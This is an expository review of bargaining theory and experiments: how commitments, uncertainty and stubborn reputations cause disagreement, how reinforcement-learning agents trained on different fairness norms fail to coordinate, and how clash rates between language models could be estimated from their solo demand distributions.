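Assuming a fixed chance that a commitment succeeds also has a questionable implication. If both sides claim everything and both commitments fail, both sides back down in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model. In an earlier draft, Dutta objects that a bargainer who expects the other to back down would want to stand firm. The chance of success should therefore come from the bargainers' choices, which may depend on what each side demanded.

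Dutta's model keeps Crawford's structure, but after both sides make their demands, each learns how much the other would lose by retreating. The model suits disputes in which that loss depends on public opinion. In 2011, for example, the campaigner Anna Hazare and the Indian government made incompatible demands about an anti-corruption bill when nobody knew which side the public would support. Rallies and polls soon showed that Hazare had more to lose by retreating, and the government backed down.

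If the cost of backing down is either zero or prohibitive, more openness does not rule out disagreement. There is always an equilibrium in which both sides demand everything and disagree with probability *q*². This is possible because, when neither side has a cost, both may expect the same side to back down whatever each has demanded, so the other gains nothing by asking for less. Disagreement can persist even if both sides are certain to face the same cost. Dutta's proposition again gives a rate of *q*² in that case, but neither side can back down when the shared cost is prohibitive, so the model implies a rate of *q*.

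The result reverses if the shared cost can take any value in a range and each side observes it with a slight error. Suppose the demands are 80 and 60. Backing down would give the first side 40 minus the cost and the second side 20 minus the cost. If the cost is above 40, neither backs down. If it is between 20 and 40, only the first side can gain by backing down. If it is below 20, either side could back down, and without the observation errors there would be no way to tell which one would.

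The errors determine which side gives way. If the first side observes a cost just below 20, it must allow that the second side may have observed one just above 20 and will certainly stand firm, so the first side gives way. The second side can work this out, so it stands firm at costs just below 20 too. The same reasoning then applies to slightly lower costs, and so on down to zero. The side with the larger demand therefore gives way whenever anyone does, so each side would rather have demanded less than the other. Dutta proves that no clashing pair of demands can then be an equilibrium, provided that the errors are small enough and the bargainers do not choose their demands at random.

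Dutta's model also rules out disagreement when each side has its own independent cost and high costs are at least as likely as under a uniform distribution.

Two populations of agents with the same average rigidity could thus have very different disagreement rates. If agents with larger demands are more likely to back down, agents have a reason to ask for less, and demands should fall. If rigidity does not depend on the demand, nothing discourages an agent from asking for more. A test that measures rigidity at only one level of demand cannot distinguish these cases.

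### What people do with irrevocable commitments

Chlaß and Miettinen tested how people use commitments that cannot fail. In each of 16 rounds, 288 students in Jena were paired with new partners to divide €12. A proposer made a final offer, which a responder accepted or rejected. If they reached no agreement, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. Some responders could first commit to a minimum share, which the proposer saw before making the offer. In another version, both players made such commitments simultaneously, and incompatible commitments automatically ended the round without agreement.

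The theory predicts that if everyone were selfish and rational, responders would commit to €10 and proposers would accept the remaining €2. Nobody committed to that much. Responders who could commit asked for about €6.40 on average. When both players could commit, nearly all of them asked for €5 or €6 by the last rounds, and almost every pair reached a deal. The agreement rate in the final round was about 26 percentage points higher when both players could commit than when neither could, and 21 points higher when only the responder could.

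Chlaß and Miettinen suggest that people reward partners who leave them room to choose, or that they care about having equal opportunities. The equal split was also an obvious focal point. Equally sharing the gain over the disagreement payoffs would have given the proposer €7 and the responder €5, but by the end almost no proposer insisted on €7.

The experiment shows that people who can bind themselves to a large demand may choose a moderate one, at least when they have several rounds to learn what others do. This is consistent with Ellingsen and Miettinen's result that both sides claim everything, because that result holds only when commitments sometimes fail.

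People may also pay less attention to their partner's commitments than the models assume. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders chose both a minimum share and a cost of backing down from it. Proposers conceded more to responders who had made backing down too expensive. But responders committed in much the same way whether or not they would know about any earlier commitment by the proposer. In the models, an agent that knows its partner has committed should never commit to an incompatible demand.

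### Uncertainty without commitment

Bargaining can also fail when neither side tries to commit. Suppose that demands are final, as in the Nash demand game, and that an agent believes its partner's demand is equally likely to fall anywhere within a distance *s* of one half. This is a second simplified illustration. If the agent asks for *x*, there is a deal when the partner asks for no more than 1 − *x*. For demands between ½ − *s* and ½ + *s*, the agent's average share is

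*x* × (½ + *s* − *x*) / (2*s*).

This is largest at *x* = ¼ + *s*/2. But the agent can also guarantee a deal by asking for ½ − *s*, and it has no reason to ask for less than that. The gamble is better than the guarantee only if ¼ + *s*/2 is greater than ½ − *s*, which means that *s* must be greater than 1/6. Substituting the best demand into the probability of a clash gives

disagreement rate = ¾ − 1/(8*s*) if *s* is greater than 1/6, and zero otherwise.

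| Partner's demand falls between | Agent's best demand | Disagreement rate | Agent's average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **45 and 55** | 45 | 0% | 45 |
| **40 and 60** | 40 | 0% | 40 |
| **33.3 and 66.7** | 33.3 | 0% | 33.3 |
| **25 and 75** | 37.5 | 25% | 28.1 |
| **10 and 90** | 45 | 44% | 25.3 |

Mild uncertainty makes the agent ask for less because a small concession makes a deal much more likely. If the partner's demand falls between 40 and 60, lowering the agent's demand by one point raises the chance of a deal by five percentage points. With at least 40 at stake, the agent gains 2 points or more on average from this and gives up at most 1, so it keeps conceding until a deal is certain. If the range is 25 to 75, each point conceded raises the chance of a deal by only two percentage points. An agent already down to 26 would gain about half a point by giving up one more, so it does better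 to stop earlier and accept some risk of impasse.

The disagreement rates assume that the agent's belief is accurate. If two agents both expected demands between 25 and 75 and both made the best reply, each would ask for 37.5. They would always agree and leave 25 unclaimed. Uncertainty about a partner therefore leads to failures only if partners' demands actually vary. Solo demand distributions measure this variation in both people and language models.

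Underestimating how much demands vary makes failure more likely. An agent that expects demands between 45 and 55 will ask for 45. If the true range is 25 to 75, it fails in 40 percent of encounters, compared with 25 percent if it had known the range, but its average share falls only from 28.1 to 27. Because it loses so little, the agent would have little reason to correct the mistake, even though its partners also lose from the extra failures.

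In *From ultimatum to Nash bargaining*, Fischer, Güth and colleagues (2006) combined commitment and uncertainty in an experiment that resembles Schelling's crossing letters. Sixty people in Berlin, mostly students, played 60 rounds with changing partners and 100 units to divide in each round. The first player stated a final demand, which the second player saw with a probability that both knew. The second player could accept or reject the demand if they saw it, but otherwise had to state their own, as in the Nash demand game.

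| Chance that the second player sees the demand | First player's average demand | Second player's average demand when it is unseen | No deal when it is seen | No deal when it is unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 58.6 | 44.9 | 22% | 43% |
| **70%** | 55.7 | 47.8 | 11% | 38% |
| **30%** | 50.5 | 49.0 | 1% | 5% |
| **10%** | 50.3 | 49.5 | 0% | 7% |

First players asked for more when their demand was likely to be seen by the other side. Second players who had not seen the demand lowered their own in response, but not by enough. When the chance of being seen was 90 or 70 percent, the two average demands added up to 103.5. Fischer and colleagues' theory predicted that second players would lower their demands to fit the larger one whether or not they saw it, so there would be no failures. In practice, players in both roles asked for exactly 50 more often than any other amount in every condition.

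Disagreement was more common when there was a better chance of announcing a commitment. Counting seen and unseen demands together, 24 percent of encounters failed when the chance of being seen was 90 percent, and 6 percent failed when it was 10 percent. The 43 percent rate is imprecise because it comes from only 49 encounters, but the 38 percent rate comes from 134.

In the 10 percent condition, second players almost never saw the first player's demand, but they rarely clashed with it because they could guess that it was 50. Failures became common when some first players had a reason to ask for more and second players could not tell which ones did.

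### A reputation for stubbornness

A bargainer who cannot make a binding commitment may still convince others that it will never back down. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) studies bargaining over time in which each side might be inflexible, demanding a fixed share and never accepting less. Most bargainers are rational, but their opponents cannot immediately tell which ones are.

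Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022) explain in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types* that rational bargainers must sometimes imitate inflexible ones. If they never did, anyone who insisted on 70 would have to be inflexible, and a rational opponent would give in at once. But a rational bargainer could exploit this by insisting on 70. Once some do, the demand no longer proves that a bargainer is inflexible, and the opponent has a reason to hold out. Economists call the result a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up.

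Larger demands can make delays much longer, because a side that gives in gets so little that it loses little by waiting. Suppose both sides insist on 60 out of 100, and each day of delay reduces the value of a deal by 1 percent. A side that gives in gets 40, so it loses 0.4 by waiting one more day. If the other side gives in first, it gets 60, a gain of 20. Waiting is just worthwhile if the other side has a 2 percent chance of giving in each day, and in equilibrium each side gives in at that rate. If both insist on 80, a side loses 0.2 by waiting a day and could gain 60, so the daily chance falls to a third of 1 percent.

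Permanent disagreement is rare in such a model if inflexible types are rare. If 10 percent of bargainers on each side are inflexible and their demands clash, only 1 percent of encounters never end in a deal. Most of the loss comes from late deals. A study with a deadline would count some of these as disagreements. Without a deadline, it might report a low disagreement rate and miss most of the loss.

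In Abreu and Gul's model, the delay and the waste disappear as the probability of inflexible types approaches zero. When such types are rare, building a convincing reputation for inflexibility takes a long time, and the side that would need longer tends to give in at the start. If there are many kinds of inflexible type, the more patient side also gets the larger share.

In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) derive a war of attrition without assuming any inflexible types. In their model, commitments wear off at random times, and negotiators can then make new ones.

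Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (*Bargaining and Reputation*, 2015) tested Abreu and Gul's model by adding inflexible types to a laboratory experiment. Subjects made simultaneous demands and, if these were incompatible, repeatedly chose whether to insist or give in. As the theory predicts, subjects imitated the inflexible types. In a similar experiment, Malik, Mihm and colleagues (*Gender differences in bargaining with asymmetric information*) found that men imitated inflexible types more than women did, but only when players did not know each other's gender. Pairs of men also took longer to agree than other pairs.

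Heggedal and colleagues asked whether a good alternative to a deal would discourage people from imitating players who never lower their demands. Their subjects took turns making offers over an amount that shrank by 10 percent after each round. Some faced robot players that always demanded 70 percent, and everyone knew how common the robots were. In some versions, either player could end the talks, which gave both players a third of the amount. Giving in to a robot yielded only 30 percent, so a selfish player would rather end the talks, and imitating a robot should no longer work.

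With robots present, the option to leave sharply reduced both imitation and delay. Without robots, it reduced delay but had no detectable effect on imitation, even though some human subjects were stubborn. Heggedal and colleagues conclude that the option deters imitation only if players share a belief about what an inflexible demand looks like, and the robots had established that it was 70 percent.

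Subjects reached outcomes faster but were no better off overall. Whenever someone left, the two players together got two-thirds of what a deal in that round would have given them, and subjects left more often than the theory predicts. Some gave up money to avoid accepting an unequal offer, which Heggedal and colleagues attribute to a preference for fairness.

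## Learning agents trained on different fairness norms

Developers can build software agents to follow different fairness norms and see what happens when they meet, whereas experimenters can suggest a norm to human subjects but cannot make them hold it. Stastny and colleagues reported a test of this kind in a paper for two workshops at NeurIPS 2021, a machine-learning conference. Their agents were very simple by current standards. They learned by reinforcement, adjusting their behaviour over many games to earn more reward, and could not use language. Their scores are not forecasts for language models. The study is useful because the researchers usually knew which norm an agent followed, so they could tell when a clash of norms caused a failure.

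### When fair rules pick different outcomes

Stastny and colleagues define a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the two players rank differently. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Choosing which side of the road to drive on is not a bargaining problem, because drivers only care that everyone chooses the same side.

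Their smallest example is a version of the battle of the sexes, in which two agents each choose between concerts of Bach (B) and Stravinsky (S). The first number in each cell is the first agent's payoff.

| | Second agent chooses B | Second agent chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent chooses B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First agent chooses S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each welfare function scores the possible outcomes. The utilitarian function adds the two agents' payoffs, the egalitarian function takes the smaller payoff, and the Nash function multiplies the agents' gains over what they would get if they disagreed. The agents could also choose between the concerts by flipping a coin that both can see, which would give them average payoffs of 3 and 1.5.

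| Welfare function | Both choose B | Both choose S | Shared coin | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian (total)** | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | Both choose B |
| **Egalitarian (worse-off agent)** | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | Both choose S |
| **Nash (product)** | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | Shared coin |

A fourth rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get. It also selects the coin, which gives each agent three-quarters of its maximum.

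If one developer trains an agent to maximize the total payoff and another trains an agent to help whichever side is worse off, one agent chooses B, the other chooses S, and both get zero. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. Under either norm, this outcome is worse than attending either concert together.

Neither agent has to be selfish for this to happen. Suppose the first agent follows the egalitarian rule and the second the utilitarian one. Each then chooses the concert that is better for its partner, and both get zero because they have to make the same choice. In a Nash demand game, two such modest demands would be compatible and leave something unclaimed.

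Some demands have no reasonable norm behind them. Suppose the two equilibria had payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second agent would prefer (1, 11), but that outcome has a smaller total, a smaller product and a lower payoff for the worse-off agent. Stastny and colleagues say no impartial welfare function would choose it, where impartial means that swapping the two agents' payoffs does not change the score. An agent that held out for 11 would just be greedy, and they reserve the term "normative disagreement" for conflicts between principled rules.

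The conflict between the utilitarian and egalitarian rules also depends on the units. If the first agent's payoffs are halved, the two concerts give payoffs of (2, 1) and (1, 2). Both concerts then have the same total and the same smaller payoff, so neither rule favors one over the other. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules select the coin at either scale. Companies dividing dollars have an obvious common unit, but if the payoffs represent how much each company values an outcome, two developers could disagree about the scale before they choose a norm.

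### Why a symmetric game hides the problem

Researchers often use a version of this game that pays (3, 2) if both agents choose B and (2, 3) if both choose S. The game is symmetric because the reverse of every possible pair of payoffs is also possible. At either concert, the payoffs total 5, the smaller is 2 and their product is 6. If the agents choose the concert by a shared coin flip, each gets 2.5 on average, which keeps the total at 5 and raises both the smaller payoff and the product. The coin flip scores at least as well as either concert under every impartial welfare function, so developers with different ideas of fairness could give their agents the same instructions.

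Agents can fail in the symmetric game too, because they have no coin that both can see or never learned to use one. Stastny and colleagues note that one of their learning methods would fail there without modification. Such a failure would not show that the agents had different norms, and agents that succeed might still be unable to handle a difference in norms.

### The design of the experiment

Stastny and colleagues used four environments. Two were social dilemmas with one obvious way to cooperate, and two left room for norms to conflict.

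| Environment | What the agents do | Can fairness norms conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeated prisoner's dilemma** | Each chooses whether to cooperate or exploit the other | No |
| **Coin Game** | Each gets 1 for any coin it collects and loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour | No |
| **Repeated asymmetric game** | Each chooses B or S, with the payoffs above | Yes |
| **Asymmetric Coin Game** | They collect some coins together, which helps one agent more, and can each take others alone | Yes |

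The last environment is also a social dilemma. The agents' total reward is largest if they always go for the shared coins. Under a norm that also includes equality, the agent that benefits less can sometimes take a coin for itself.

The agents learned by one of two methods. In one, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), an agent accounts for how a change in its own behaviour will affect what its partner learns. LOLA has no explicit welfare function, so the researchers sorted the trained agents by the outcomes they reached.

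The other method adapts an algorithm called approximate Markov tit-for-tat, and here the developer does choose a welfare function. The agent learns how both sides would act to maximize that function and how to punish a partner by minimizing the partner's reward. During play, it compares the partner's actions with the cooperative ones and punishes what it classifies as cheating. Some agents used the total of both sides' rewards as the welfare function, while others used that total minus a penalty for inequality between the two sides' accumulated rewards.

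The researchers then compared self-play, cross-play between agents with the same norm, and cross-play between agents with different norms. Same-norm cross-play is an essential control because agents from separate training runs may fail to coordinate for reasons unrelated to fairness. Only the additional loss in different-norm pairs suggests disagreement over norms.

Scoring the pairs by their total payoff would have taken the utilitarians' side. The researchers instead scored each result by every norm used in that environment and kept the highest score:

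normalized score = the largest value, across norms, of (welfare achieved − welfare at disagreement) / (best possible welfare − welfare at disagreement).

In the B-or-S game, for example, a pair that always chooses B scores 5/5 = 1 by the utilitarian norm, and a pair that always chooses S scores 2/2 = 1 by the egalitarian norm. A pair that always clashes scores 0. If a pair chooses B together in half the rounds and clashes in the rest, its average total is 2.5 and it scores 0.5. One minus the score is therefore a rough measure of the disagreement rate in this game. It is not exact, because a pair that used the shared coin would never clash but would score only 0.9.

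### What happened when the norms differed

In the two ordinary social dilemmas, agents typically cooperated about as much in cross-play as in self-play. In the two bargaining problems, same-norm pairs did slightly worse in cross-play, and different-norm pairs did much worse. Playing with unfamiliar partners does not fully explain this drop, because agents also faced unfamiliar partners in the prisoner's dilemma, where there was only one sensible idea of cooperation to learn.

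In the asymmetric Coin Game, the tit-for-tat agents' cross-play scores also depended on which side held which norm. The table includes flexible agents that accept either norm.

| | Second agent: total only | Second agent: inequality-averse only | Second agent: either norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent: total only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **First agent: inequality-averse only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
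| **First agent: either norm** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Two pairings of the same two rigid norms score 0.12 and 0.92. A likely reason is that the norms lead to incompatible demands in only one of them. If the agent that benefits less from the shared coins is inequality-averse, it sometimes takes a coin for itself, and a partner that cares only about the total may classify this as cheating and punish it. With the norms reversed, the favoured agent would tolerate its partner taking a coin, but the partner has no wish to, so there is nothing to punish. Predicting whether two agents will fail therefore requires knowing what each will demand in its particular role, not just that their norms differ.

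The LOLA results are more mixed. In the repeated B-or-S game, separate training runs settled on different concerts, and agents from different runs failed to coordinate when paired. These agents were given no norm, so incompatible conventions can arise even when two developers use the same algorithm and express no view about fairness. But in the asymmetric Coin Game, LOLA agents mostly settled near the egalitarian outcome. Agents whose outcomes were slightly closer to the largest total payoff were labelled utilitarian, and pairing them with the others caused little extra loss. The strong effect of different norms in the Coin Game comes from the tit-for-tat agents.

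The researchers also discarded some tit-for-tat agents that were trained to maximize the total in the B-or-S game but learned to choose S instead. Discarding them makes the comparison between norms cleaner, but a company might deploy such an agent without noticing. The agent would get a perfect self-play score if the egalitarian norm were among those used for scoring.

The agents had no way to respond to a partner that followed another norm. Uncertainty about the partner's rewards did not cause the failures, because every agent, unlike many of Roth's human subjects, had full information about the other's payoffs in B-or-S.

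### Agents that can change norms

Ordinary tit-for-tat agents respond badly to normative disagreement in two ways. In the B-or-S game they do not recognize a clash as cheating, so they do nothing about it and clash again. In the asymmetric Coin Game they can mistake another norm for cheating and punish it. Stastny and colleagues therefore built norm-adaptive agents, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. Each has a list of acceptable welfare functions and proceeds as follows:

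1. It starts with one norm from its list, chosen at random or by preference.
2. It watches whether its partner's behaviour fits a different welfare function.
3. If so, it draws a norm from its list again instead of punishing.
4. If the partner is cheating by any norm it recognizes, it punishes as before.

Suppose two agents in the B-or-S game accept both norms, choose between the norms at random with equal probability, and notice a mismatch after one round. They clash with probability ½ in the first round and with the same probability after each clash. On average they lose one round before they match, which is 5 percent of a 20-round game. The random draw matters because if both agents switched after every clash, a pair that started on opposite norms would swap norms and keep clashing.

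In experiments with this game, coordination failed only if the two agents' lists had no norm in common. If the lists share a norm, repeated draws eventually bring both agents to it, and then neither has a reason to draw again. No sequence of draws can produce a match if, for example, one agent accepts only the total and the other only the inequality-averse rule. Only one agent needs to be flexible to avoid failure, as long as its list includes the norm its partner accepts.

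The results were less clear-cut in the asymmetric Coin Game. Making the second agent flexible raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69, and making the first agent flexible instead raised it to 0.91. The 0.69 is still below the 0.82 that two total-maximizing agents achieved. The rigid agent may have punished its partner before the partner settled on maximizing the total.

A developer also had to write the list of norms in advance. *ConventionPlay* (2026), a later paper on training agents to work with unfamiliar partners, identifies conventions automatically from a cross-play matrix, a table of how well each agent in a training population does with every other. But it measures compatibility by the pair's joint return, which does not show whether one agent gains at the other's expense.

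### The price of being flexible

A flexible agent avoids failure by giving its partner a say in which norm they follow, which a rigid partner can exploit. Suppose the first agent prefers the utilitarian norm, which gives it a payoff of 4, and the second prefers the egalitarian norm, which gives it 2. Each developer chooses between an agent that insists on its preferred norm and one that accepts both. Ignoring the few rounds lost while the agents search for a match, the average payoffs per round are as follows.

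| | Second agent is rigid | Second agent is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent is rigid** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **First agent is flexible** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

An agent does better by being flexible when its partner is rigid. Stastny and colleagues argue that developers who foresee failure therefore have an incentive to accept other norms besides their favourite. But an agent does better by being rigid when its partner is flexible, which is the same problem as in the models of commitment. If the developers randomize, each builds a rigid agent with probability 1/3 in equilibrium, so in one pair out of nine both agents are rigid and never agree. Norm-adaptive agents can reduce the disagreement rate from 100 percent to about 11 percent in this example, but self-interested developers would not always build them.

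An agent can also exploit its partner without being completely rigid. If the first agent draws its favoured norm 90 percent of the time and the second draws each norm half the time, they match in half the rounds, and 90 percent of those matches favour the first agent. If both draw their own favourite 90 percent of the time, they match in only 18 percent of the rounds and lose between four and five rounds on average before they agree.

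Stastny and colleagues prove that this tradeoff does not depend on their particular algorithm. The B-or-S game shows why. Suppose the first agent's policy is part of an equilibrium in which both agents choose B and the second agent gets 1. The second agent cannot get more than 1 by holding out for S, because if it could, choosing B together would not be an equilibrium. By the same argument, the first agent can get at most 2 by holding out for B against a policy that supports S. If two agents whose policies cannot be exploited in this way each insist on their own norm, they can therefore get at most 2 and 1, a total of 3, compared with 4 or 5 when they agree. The limit applies even if they can communicate.

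The agents may need some way to coordinate to reach payoffs of 2 and 1. If each agent treats the other's norm as a violation and punishes it forever, both can do much worse. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies a possible remedy for agents that can read each other's source code. For example, two assistants may be scheduling a meeting with three possible slots. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. Each assistant may insist on its favourite slot by default. If the defaults clash, the programs check whether both would accept the same better outcome instead, such as the third slot. If not, they keep their defaults.

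DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about what players believe, each player is willing to renegotiate at least far enough to get the lowest payoff it would receive in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In the B-or-S game, this guarantees payoffs of 2 and 1, the same as the limit above. The guarantee reduces the losses from a clash without requiring the agents to share a norm, and a player does not expect to get a worse deal by offering it. But it requires each program to read the other accurately, which separately owned negotiating systems may not allow.

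### Has anyone repeated the test with language models?

A full replication would pair language models that follow different impartial norms in an asymmetric bargaining problem, impose a loss if they disagree, and include same-norm pairs as a control. None of the language-model studies below does all of this.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest in design, which concerns driving. It used two copies of GPT-3.5, one fine-tuned on US rules for making way for an ambulance and the other on Indian rules. The first learned to pull over to the right and the second to the left. They blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning. This shows that separate training can make language models incompatible, but both agents had the same goal of letting the ambulance through, so it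 was not a bargaining problem. The comparison also lacks pairs fine-tuned on the same rules, which would show how much of the failure came from the difference in rules.

Other researchers have used games with conflicting interests but not conflicting norms. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), language models play a battle of the sexes with payoffs of (10, 7) or (7, 10). Both outcomes have a total of 17 and a smaller payoff of 7, so this symmetric game can't reveal a conflict between maximizing the total and maximizing the smaller payoff. *FAIRGAME* (2025) assigns personalities to the models in the same kind of game and finds much less cooperation when a personality is selfish, but a selfish personality doesn't represent a competing idea of fairness.

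*Sharing the Road* (2026) gives language-model driving agents either fair or aggressive objectives. When only one side was fair, the agreement rate differed by about 29 percentage points depending on whether that side represented the automated or the human-driven vehicles. As in the asymmetric Coin Game, the effect of an objective depended on which role had it. But this experiment also compares fairness with aggression rather than two fairness norms with each other.

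Some evidence suggests that language models would bring different norms to such a test without special training. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) asked groups of language-model agents to choose a principle for distributing income before they knew their own place in the distribution. Groups running on Chinese models chose to maximize the lowest income in 14 of 33 cases, compared with 4 of 33 for groups running on US models. Most of the others chose to maximize average income with a guaranteed minimum. Four of the Chinese-model groups and six of the US-model groups reached no agreement. Stastny and colleagues had suggested training agents to deliberate about principles in this way. However, no agent in this study knew which principle would favour it, so the agents had less reason to disagree than two companies' negotiators would.

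Giving a language model a norm may not be enough to make it follow that norm. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) gave one agent documents describing one of six ethical frameworks and had it debate the allocation of hospital resources with another agent. Agents given the utilitarian framework scored lower on expected survival, the study's utilitarian measure, than agents told to prioritise the disadvantaged (5.17 against 5.54). The partner either had no assigned framework or was told to discriminate against certain patients, so none of the 600 debates paired two of the six frameworks. A repeat of the 2021 test would need to check each agent's norm from its behaviour before pairing it with another.

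## Language models in the Nash demand game

Before pairing two language models that may follow different norms, a researcher needs to know what each one demands. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Felipe Affonso had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, including a Nash demand game over 100 tokens.

### What the models asked for

Each demand game lasted ten rounds against the same partner. The prompt gave the number of rounds and both players' previous moves. Sixteen models, most of them cheaper, played against each other and against copies of themselves, with five games for each pairing. The other nine models were generally more capable, but they played only against programmed strategies, once each.

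In cross-play, the models' average demands ranged from 32 to 51 tokens. Anthropic's models averaged 32 to 41, and OpenAI's newest models averaged more. The models differed much more in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, where their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 percent. Affonso concludes that a model's cooperativeness is unrelated to how aggressively it bargains.

That conclusion goes a little too far. The four models that cooperated about 70 percent of the time are all among the nine that never played against another model, so they have no cross-play demands. Affonso reports no correlation between the two measures, and the differences between developers suggest the opposite, since OpenAI's newest small models cooperated least. A safer conclusion is that cooperation is a poor guide to the size of a demand. Among the sixteen models with cross-play, the most cooperative cooperated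 38 times as often as the least cooperative, while the highest average demand was only 1.6 times the lowest.

Average demands do not show how often the models clashed. Affonso measured the average demand and how much demands varied within a game. Neither the paper nor its supplement gives first-round demands or clash rates. An average over ten rounds also mixes a model's opening demand with its reactions to earlier rounds. A model that opens at 59, clashes, and then demands 39 in the remaining nine rounds has the same average as a model that always demands 41.

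Affonso published the round-by-round data, so anyone could recover the opening demands. Each of the sixteen models should have made about 80 of them in cross-play and self-play. Because a model makes its opening demand before it has any history to react to, these demands would be close to solo demand distributions, although a player that expects ten rounds may open differently from one that expects a single round.

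A low average demand does not mean that a model treats less than half as its fair share. Anthropic's models proposed keeping 50 to 60 percent for themselves in Affonso's ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can only accept or reject it. In both games, players get nothing if they fail to agree, but in the demand game an agent must choose without knowing its partner's choice. Caution could explain the difference, as in the earlier model, where mild uncertainty led an agent to ask for only 40. The programmed opponents could also have lowered the more capable models' averages, if those models reduced their demands after incompatible ones.

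### Why a symmetric game is an easy test

Like the symmetric version of the B-or-S game, this game hides differences between norms, because very different rules all recommend asking for 50.

Suppose two companies provide 70 and 30 percent of a joint order that earns a discount of 100. Without a deal, the first company could still save 20 and the second nothing. Each company's agent might follow one of three rules: split the discount equally, split it in proportion to each company's share of the order, or give each side its disagreement payoff plus half of what remains. The table shows the outcome for each pair of rules, with each agent's demand in brackets.

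| | Second agent: equal split (50) | Second agent: equal gains (40) | Second agent: proportional (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent: equal split (50)** | Deal | Deal, 10 unclaimed | Deal, 20 unclaimed |
| **First agent: equal gains (60)** | No deal | Deal | Deal, 10 unclaimed |
| **First agent: proportional (70)** | No deal | No deal | Deal |

If the three rules are equally common on each side, a third of encounters fail. In the symmetric game, the same agents would always agree on 50–50.

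Caution would help here but might not be enough. If every agent asked for 9 less than its rule recommends, each would ask for 41 in the symmetric game, like the most demanding of Anthropic's models. In the asymmetric game, eight of the nine pairings would then reach a deal. The exception would be a proportional first agent, still asking for 61, paired with an equal-split partner asking for 41.

A model might also respond too little to its disagreement payoff, as Anbarci and Feltovich's subjects did. A game cannot test this if both disagreement payoffs are always zero.

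There is some evidence that tendencies measured in one setting help predict results in another. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) model an AI system as most likely to succeed when a tendency, such as risk aversion, is neither too strong nor too weak. They trained predictors of whether a model would answer a question correctly, and gave some predictors estimates of which tendencies the question called for. On benchmarks not used in training, adding these estimates raised the chance that a predictor would rank a random success above a random failure by about two percentage points on average.

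Demands also have an ideal band, since a high demand risks being incompatible with the partner's and a low one leaves money unclaimed. But the band's location depends on the partner's demand, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues leave such social settings to future work.

### Predicting a pair's clash rate

The way to predict clashes from two solo demand distributions, described earlier, can be written as a formula. For a total of 100,

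clash rate = the sum of *P*(A asks for *a*) × *P*(B asks for *b*) over every pair of demands where *a* + *b* > 100.

For example, suppose agent A asks for 50 in 80 percent of encounters and 60 in the rest. Agent B asks for 40 in 30 percent, 50 in 60 percent and 60 in 10 percent. Their average demands are 52 and 48, which add up to 100, so the demands are compatible on average. The table shows how often each pair of demands occurs.

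| | B asks for 40 (30%) | B asks for 50 (60%) | B asks for 60 (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A asks for 50 (80%)** | 24%, deal | 48%, deal | 8%, clash |
| **A asks for 60 (20%)** | 6%, deal | 12%, clash | 2%, clash |

A and B make incompatible demands in 8 + 12 + 2 = 22 percent of encounters. The same calculation gives 36 percent when A plays a copy of itself and 13 percent when B does. If each developer tested its agent only in self-play, A's developer would overestimate the failure rate between A and B, and B's developer would underestimate it.

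The table also shows that A would earn more against B, and reduce the clash rate to 10 percent, by always asking for 50. Asking for 50 succeeds 90 percent of the time and earns 45 on average, while asking for 60 succeeds 30 percent of the time and earns 18.

Economists have used this approach to get more precise estimates from laboratory data. *Recombinant Estimation for Normal-Form Games, with Applications to Auctions and Bargaining* (Reiley and Mullin, 2000) takes each player's complete strategy and calculates the result of every possible match. In an auction and an ultimatum game, this improved precision as much as increasing the sample by 40 to 200 percent. The number of matches increases by much more than that, but many share a player and so add little new information.

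Sampling demands from each language model, instead of running every pairing, could save many queries. Sixteen models form 136 pairings, including each model with itself. Collecting 100 demands from each model takes 1,600 queries and gives an estimate of the clash rate for every pairing. Running 100 one-round encounters for each pairing would take 27,200 queries. Five encounters per pairing, as in Affonso's design, are too few to estimate a first-round clash rate directly. If the true rate is 22 percent, there is a 29 percent chance of seeing no clash in five encounters.

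### From clashes to final disagreements

If the agents can revise their demands and one concession is enough to settle a clash, the earlier formula for the disagreement rate applies. With rigidities of 0.7 and 0.5, A and B would fail to reach a deal in 7.7 percent of encounters (0.22 × 0.7 × 0.5).

The failure rate depends heavily on the rule for settling a clash. If both agents had to give way before their demands would fit, as could happen when both ask for 60 and neither will go below 50, one stubborn agent would be enough to prevent a deal. The pair would then fail in 85 percent of clashes, or 18.7 percent of encounters.

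One rigidity per agent may also be too simple. Suppose that both A and B hold a demand of 50 with probability 0.9 but hold a demand of 60 with probability only 0.3, and that one concession is again enough. Multiplying the three clash cells by the matching rigidities gives

(0.08 × 0.9 × 0.3) + (0.12 × 0.3 × 0.9) + (0.02 × 0.3 × 0.3) = 5.6 percent.

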